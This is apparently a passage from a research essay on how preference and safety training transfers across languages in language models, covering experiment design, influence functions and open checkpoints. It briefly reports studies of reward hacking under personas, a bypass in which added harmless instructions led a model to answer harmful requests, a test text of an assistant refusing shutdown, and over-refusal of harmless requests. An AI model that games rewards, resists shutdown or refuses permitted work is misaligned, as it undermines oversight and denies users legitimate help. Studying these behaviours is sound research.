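The English step makes tea more likely in German too, because the two states have the same meaning entry. The German step then lowers the probability of tea in English from 73% to 56%. If training keeps alternating, the changes to the weight on meaning largely cancel, while the changes to the weight on language add up. Eventually the model gives opposite answers in the two languages, even though it represents the question's meaning the same way in both.

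Changes during training are therefore more informative than the final answers. Researchers could train a model to prefer tea in English, then coffee in German, and measure how far the English preference for tea falls during the second stage. If the two preferences shared no internal representations, the English preference would stay at 73%. Researchers would also need to train a copy of the model on unrelated German comparisons in the second stage, because any further training may weaken the English preference.

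The translation explanation predicts no change in a held-out language such as Korean. If representations are shared, the result depends on how the model encodes Korean. With weights of (0, 3), a Korean state of (2, 0) gives a 50% probability of choosing tea, while a state of (2, 0.5), slightly closer to English, gives 82%. An unchanged result in Korean could mean that neither preference transferred or that the two cancelled out. Training on more English than German comparisons could help distinguish these cases, because if the preferences had cancelled out, Korean answers should then shift towards tea.

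A second copy of the model should learn the preferences the other way round, with coffee in English and tea in German. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of swap for information in a prompt. The model answers a question about a long text that gives one surname in one language and a conflicting surname in another. The researchers then swap the surnames between the languages. Language determined the model's choice if its answer changes to stay with the same language, but not if it picks the same surname both times. The design has 240 such pairs. In the preference experiment, a Korean answer that favours tea in both copies would not have come from either set of comparisons.

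Training can also tie a behaviour to its context within one language. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured) under a prompt that gave them a persona. With a persona called Competitor, the behaviour scored 34.6 points on a measure of how narrowly it stayed with that prompt. The score fell to 2.0 when the researchers first trained the model on 8,000 ordinary web texts to respond under the Competitor prompt as it would under its default prompt. German could act as a context in the same way, with behaviour learned in German staying mostly in German.

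### Translated text without preferences

The same two-stage method could test whether translated data helps English preferences transfer to German by making the model's representations of the two languages more alike. Researchers would first train one copy of a model on neutral English texts, such as weather reports and manuals, paired with their German translations. A control copy would train on the same texts unpaired, so that it saw as much of each language. Both copies would then learn preferences from English comparisons alone.

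If German answers changed more in the first copy, parallel text would have increased the transfer without teaching any preferences in German. The experiment might well find no difference, because Veitsman and colleagues found that making a model's states more alike did not reliably improve transfer. But if translated preferences changed German answers much more than English preferences plus neutral translations did, that would support the translation explanation.

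### Controls

A model trained on translated data usually trains on more examples than an English-only one, so the effect of more data can look like a benefit of more languages. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, trained models to decide whether a word such as "date" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their multilingual training set had about 122,400 examples, compared with 15,100 in the English set. When they cut both sets to 8,750, the accuracy of XLM-R trained on the multilingual set fell by 2.7 to 5.0 points across the four test sets, while its accuracy with English training never fell by more than 1.5. English training then gave the best results on most of the test sets. It also beat multilingual training when the researchers left the test language out of both training sets.

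Equal totals create another imbalance, because a translated version with 10,000 preference comparisons split evenly between two languages has only 5,000 in English. In their study of bilingual pretraining, Mukherjee and colleagues matched the amount of English in some experiments and the total amount of training in others. They also ran experiments in which the two models had no English documents in common. Researchers can match preference data in the same ways.

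Versions with equal data may still learn the behaviour to different degrees. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied personas that a model learns in one subject area and then shows in others. Let $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ be how often the persona appears in the trained area and elsewhere. Across many training runs, the two rates roughly followed a line:

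$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so weaker transfer usually meant that the model had learned the persona less well. The study did not test different languages. If the pattern holds for them, researchers should train each version for several lengths of time and compare German rates at the same English rate.

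When the researchers trained only the later layers on unsafe behaviour, the behaviour spread less to other areas, though the model still learned it well in the trained one. This suggests a test of the shared-representation explanation. Models usually share more between languages in their middle layers than in their last ones, so if the explanation is right, training only the last layers on English should produce less change in German for the same rate in English.

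The probit also helps with ceiling effects, which make two versions look alike because neither has much room left to improve. If the untuned, English-only and translated versions refuse 20%, 95% and 99% of harmful requests, $R$ is 0.95 when calculated from the rates themselves and 0.78 when calculated from their probits. Harder test prompts, which leave every version well below 100%, work better than either calculation.

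The experiments should also use source languages other than English. If training on Korean preference comparisons changes English answers as much as training on English ones changes Korean answers, the transfer does not depend on a special role for English. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training in Hindi or Bengali raised scores in other languages by 0.97 points on average, while those two languages gained only 0.72 points from training in other languages. Training in Romance languages raised scores in other languages by 1.35 points, and Romance languages gained 1.52 points from training in others. How much a language helps others is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains from them.

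The test questions should come from native speakers of each language, because a model trained on translated text may have an unfair advantage on translated questions. The judges also need checking in each language. Suppose an AI judge recognises 95% of a model's refusals in German but only 70% in Swahili. If the model refuses 80% of requests in both, the measured refusal rates will be 76% in German and 56% in Swahili. Researchers can measure and correct for such errors by having speakers of each language label a sample of answers.

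Researchers also need to repeat each training run with different random seeds, which control things like data order. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) describes tuning Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers from ten cultures, either in English or in each culture's own language. Average scores on a general-knowledge test were almost identical, at 33.57% and 33.62%, but scores for individual cultures sometimes differed widely between the two conditions. The model tuned on Portuguese-speaking culture scored 46.41% with English data and 28.77% with translated data. Even the model for English-speaking culture, whose data should not have needed translation, scored 23.00% in one condition and 29.58% in the other. Differences of several points between single runs may therefore have little to do with language.

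Finally, the preferred answers should be about the same length in each language's data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models towards misaligned behaviour and back again. The models seemed to recover very quickly, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. Translation often changes the length of a text, so a model trained on the German data could learn to write longer answers than one trained on the English data, even though both were trained on the same preferences.

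## What can be tested on a finished model

Outside researchers cannot retrain GPT-5.4 or Claude on different preference data, because the developers publish neither the weights nor the data. The researchers have to test the finished models. How much they can learn from a finished model depends on whether they have its weights and training data, checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), or only its answers.

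### Tracing an answer to its training data

With the weights and the training data, researchers can estimate which training examples led to an answer. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes one training run per example. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If $f$ is the log-probability of a particular German answer, and $L(z)$ is the loss on a training example $z$, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

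$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Training on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that raises $f$ fastest. If the two point the same way, training on $z$ makes the German answer more likely. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

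Suppose a model has one parameter that all languages use and one that only German uses, and $\nabla f$ is (2, 1). An English example pushes the parameters in the direction (2, 0) and a German example in the direction (1, 2). Without $H$, both examples have an influence of 4. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the shared parameter as along the German one, including $H$ changes the influence to 1 for the English example and 2.5 for the German one. The Hessian can therefore determine whether the English or the German data seems to matter more. A large model's Hessian is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

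In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Their test texts included a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and a simple factual text about water. They found the ten English training sequences that most influenced each English text, then measured the influence of the same sequences on its Korean and Turkish translations. This influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

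The change probably reflects which training sequences influenced each model. In the smallest model, the most influential sequences for the shutdown conversation shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. Translation removes the shared words. In the largest model, the most influential sequences were about similar situations, such as a ship's lonely computer pleading with its crew to stay.

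This test covered only two texts and did not compare the English sequences with Korean or Turkish ones, so it doesn't show how much a model's Korean output depends on English training data. Grosse and colleagues also studied only pretraining data, so their result is not direct evidence about preferences.

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, studied fine-tuning instead. They fine-tuned XLM-R on three classification tasks, each with 2,000 examples in each of five languages, and identified the examples that most influenced the model's correct predictions. They used TracIn, which omits the Hessian and sums the similarity between gradients at several points during training. Two of the tasks used translations of the same examples, so every language had an equal chance of appearing among the most influential.

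The model relied heavily on data from other languages, even when the training data included the test language, and this reliance grew during training. For one pair of Spanish sentences that listed the same names in a different order, the three most influential training examples were in German, English and French, and the English and French ones were translations of each other. To check the influence scores, the researchers removed the most influential examples and retrained the model, which made it less confident in its correct answers. Classifying sentences is much simpler than learning preferences, but the same design would suit translated preference data.

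### Attribution for preference data

Later work has extended these methods to preferences. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts them to DPO in two small models. Let $m$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The influence of a training comparison $d$ on a German test comparison $q$ is then

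$$I(d) = \big(1 - \sigma(m_d)\big)\, \nabla m_q^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla m_d$$

As in DPO training, the factor $1 - \sigma(m_d)$ is close to zero only when $m_d$ is large, which means the model already orders the comparison correctly by a wide margin. Training tends to widen these margins, so scores from a finished model can understate how much the model learned from its training comparisons. Adding up scores from checkpoints, as TracIn does, reduces this problem.

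*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used activations instead of gradients to study the 378,341 preference comparisons used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each comparison, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the model's average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. To represent a change in the model's behaviour, they subtracted the activations for its old answer from those for its new one. Comparisons whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the behaviour vector are the likely causes of the change.

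The study examined a safety failure that appeared after DPO. The model sometimes answered harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Retraining without the 30,000 most suspect comparisons reduced harmful answers by 63%, and retraining with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in those comparisons reduced them by 78%.

None of this work compares languages, but researchers could use the same methods to measure how much the English preference data influenced a given German answer, and how much its German translation did. Activation methods, however, assume part of what the test is meant to establish. If a model represents English and German refusals similarly, the English data will score highly for a German refusal, whether or not training on that data changed the refusal. Retraining without the data would be the only reliable check.

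### How far to trust the scores

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested influence functions by training small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples ranked most influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A German comparison could likewise score highly because it shares a name or format with the test question. Influence functions also estimate the effect of removing one example, so they can miss the combined effect of removing a group. An English comparison and its translation could therefore both seem unimportant, because the model can still learn from one when the other is removed.

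*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 attribution methods and finds that those based on different principles only partly agree about which training data mattered.

Some methods work much worse across languages. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether several methods could match English questions with their Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations in a small Qwen2.5 model. They also tested whether the methods could find related maths examples without translation. The table gives the percentage each method found.

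| Method | Related maths examples | Translated general-knowledge questions | Translated maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| DataInf | 87.8 | 41.9 | 7.0 |
| LESS | 59.2 | 46.9 | 14.0 |
| HyperINF | 94.2 | 69.4 | 37.0 |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 99.9 | 62.5 | 60.0 |

A low influence score between languages is weak evidence against sharing, at least until the method that produced it has passed a test like this one. DataInf's results alone would suggest that maths training in one language hardly affects the others. But the last row shows that another method found most of the translations in the same model, which suggests that DataInf is at fault. The other method relies partly on the similarity of internal states, so it may find translations that would have little effect in training.

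### Comparing open checkpoints

Researchers can measure when a model's answers become similar across languages if they have the base model, the version trained on example answers, the version trained on preferences, and the data for each stage. Few developers release all of this. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo is the only recent, competitive model family for which all of it is available.

The comparison itself is simple. Researchers ask every checkpoint the same questions in many languages and measure how closely its answers agree with those it gives in English. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same options in two languages, and similarity of meaning for open-ended answers. The researchers then separate the languages that appear in the preference data from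 those that don't. In this invented example, the preference data contains German but no Korean:

| Language | Agreement with English before DPO | Agreement with English after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| German | 60% | 75% |
| Korean | 60% | 72% |

Translated preference data cannot explain the 12-point rise in Korean. If Korean had stayed at 60%, the result would support the translation explanation, provided pretraining had included similar amounts of German and Korean text.

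Testing every training stage matters because the stages can have different effects. Liu and colleagues found that DPO made a model more consistent across languages, but imitating example answers alone did not. But they trained on several languages at once to improve consistency, so ordinary preference tuning may have a different effect.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted how often checkpoints of open models used *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") when answering Chinese prompts. Readers also associate this pattern with chatbots in English. It became more common after training on example answers in all five model families they tested, and increased further after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

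In the public preference data, preferred answers contained the Chinese pattern more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. The models may therefore have learned the pattern directly from Chinese comparisons. They may also have learned an English version and carried it over to Chinese, but Peng and colleagues did not study the English version. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot establish which data caused the increase.

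Researchers should therefore run a language classifier over the published data before treating any language as absent from it. They should also be careful about applying the results to commercial models. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the Chinese pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, while five commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times.

### Evidence from questions alone

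Outsiders can examine only the answers of most commercial models. If a developer translated its preference data, those answers might contain translationese or English cultural defaults, and the model might behave worse in languages the developer left out. All three signs could have other causes.

*I play of the cello* (2026) introduces a test for constructions carried over from other languages, like the one in its title. Models generally assigned higher probabilities to native constructions, but much less consistently in languages such as German, Japanese and Chinese than in English. Models whose developers had put more weight on a language did better in it than in other non-English languages. The borrowed constructions may come from too little training in a language, whether or not the developer translated any preference data. The test requires sentence probabilities, which many commercial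 services do not provide.

A model can have Western cultural defaults without any English training data. Weeber and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic. The researchers suspected that the online sources used for pretraining lean towards Western culture in any language. A model that gives a Korean answer with American assumptions could likewise have learned them from Korean web pages.

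A model's style also carries over between languages to some extent. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a classifier on English texts to identify which of eight models had written them. The best version then identified the right model for 59.1% of Chinese texts and 44.8% of Persian ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Translated preference data, shared representations, pretraining and simple formatting habits could all produce this result.

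### A drop in some languages

A drop in languages outside the tuning data seems the most promising sign, because the translation explanation predicts it directly. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. They made most of the requests by translating English templates and filling in the harmful terms separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

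| Model | Original English requests | Translated requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

Olmo's results match what the translation explanation predicts for a model whose safety data is mostly English. But they also fit incomplete sharing, in which English refusals carry over only partly to other languages. Llama shows the opposite pattern, possibly because it processes some translated requests too poorly to give a harmful answer, which would make it look safer than it is.

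Having little pretraining text in a language can also cause a drop. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained 11 copies of a Llama model on refusals, each in a single language. The copies trained on other languages tended to be least safe in Latvian and Lithuanian, two of the least represented languages in the study. Each copy's refusal data also lacked most of the other test languages, so missing refusal data cannot explain why these two did worse.

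Uniform results are also hard to interpret. Qwen gave almost no unsafe answers in any set, which could mean that refusals transfer very well or that its developer trained it on refusals in many languages. GPT-OSS was just as safe, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests, and a model that refuses too much will look uniform for that reason alone. The true rate of unnecessary refusals may be lower, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

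These tests are more informative in languages that a developer is unlikely to have included in its preference data. If a model follows an unusual preference equally well in dozens of small languages, transfer through shared representations becomes a more likely explanation than translated data. But developers can cheaply machine-translate preference data into many languages, and outsiders can only guess which ones they covered.

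### The language of the question and of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning can differ from the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two languages separately. They gave nine models 847 moral dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese dataset. They presented each dilemma in both languages and told the models to reason in English or Chinese. The models had to decide whether the person telling the story was in the wrong.

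The researchers measured how far each change moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts. These are the average shifts, in percentage points:

| Dilemmas | Changing the question's language | Changing the reasoning's language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Chinese dataset | 3.3 | 6.9 |

Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the overall share about twice as much as changing the language of the question. But on the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes reversed about equally many individual verdicts in every model. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the question's language reversed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models.

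These results are compatible because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share. Suppose that changing the question's language makes 10 verdicts harsher and 10 more lenient, while changing the reasoning's language makes 5 harsher and 15 more lenient. Each change reverses 20 verdicts, but only the second moves the overall share. The claim that reasoning matters twice as much therefore applies to a model's overall severity, not to how often its verdicts reverse.

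The instructions may have changed more than the language. Li and colleagues told models, for example, to act as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which could suggest a set of values. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The models did not always follow the instructions, but among those that mostly did, reasoning language still had 1.6 times the effect of question language on the Chinese dilemmas.

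### Uniform answers through English reasoning

Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reason in Chinese even when Li and colleagues told them to. A model that reasons in English whatever the language of the question may give similar answers across languages for that reason, which neither main explanation covers.

Suppose a user asks in Korean whether to confront a friend, and the model weighs the options in written English before giving its advice in Korean, like the models that worked out Korean puzzles in English. It applies its preferences while writing English, so it needs neither Korean preference data nor any change to the internal states it uses for Korean. Even a model with entirely separate English and Korean preferences would give similar advice in both languages this way.

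Reasoning in English would not make a model's answers identical across languages. In Li and colleagues' experiment, changing only the question's language still shifted the share of verdicts by about 3.5 points. A model may miss the force of a Korean expression, or lose a politeness distinction when it translates its answer.

To measure how much English reasoning contributes, researchers can test the same model with reasoning in English, with reasoning in the language of the question, and with no reasoning. Suppose a model's English and Korean answers agree on 90% of questions when it reasons in English and on 70% in both of the other conditions. The extra 20 points would depend on English reasoning, and only the remaining agreement would need to be explained by translated preference data or shared internal representations. The no-reasoning condition matters because a model may reason less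 well in Korean. The test is difficult to run on commercial models whose developers hide or summarize the reasoning, because outsiders cannot confirm which language the model used.
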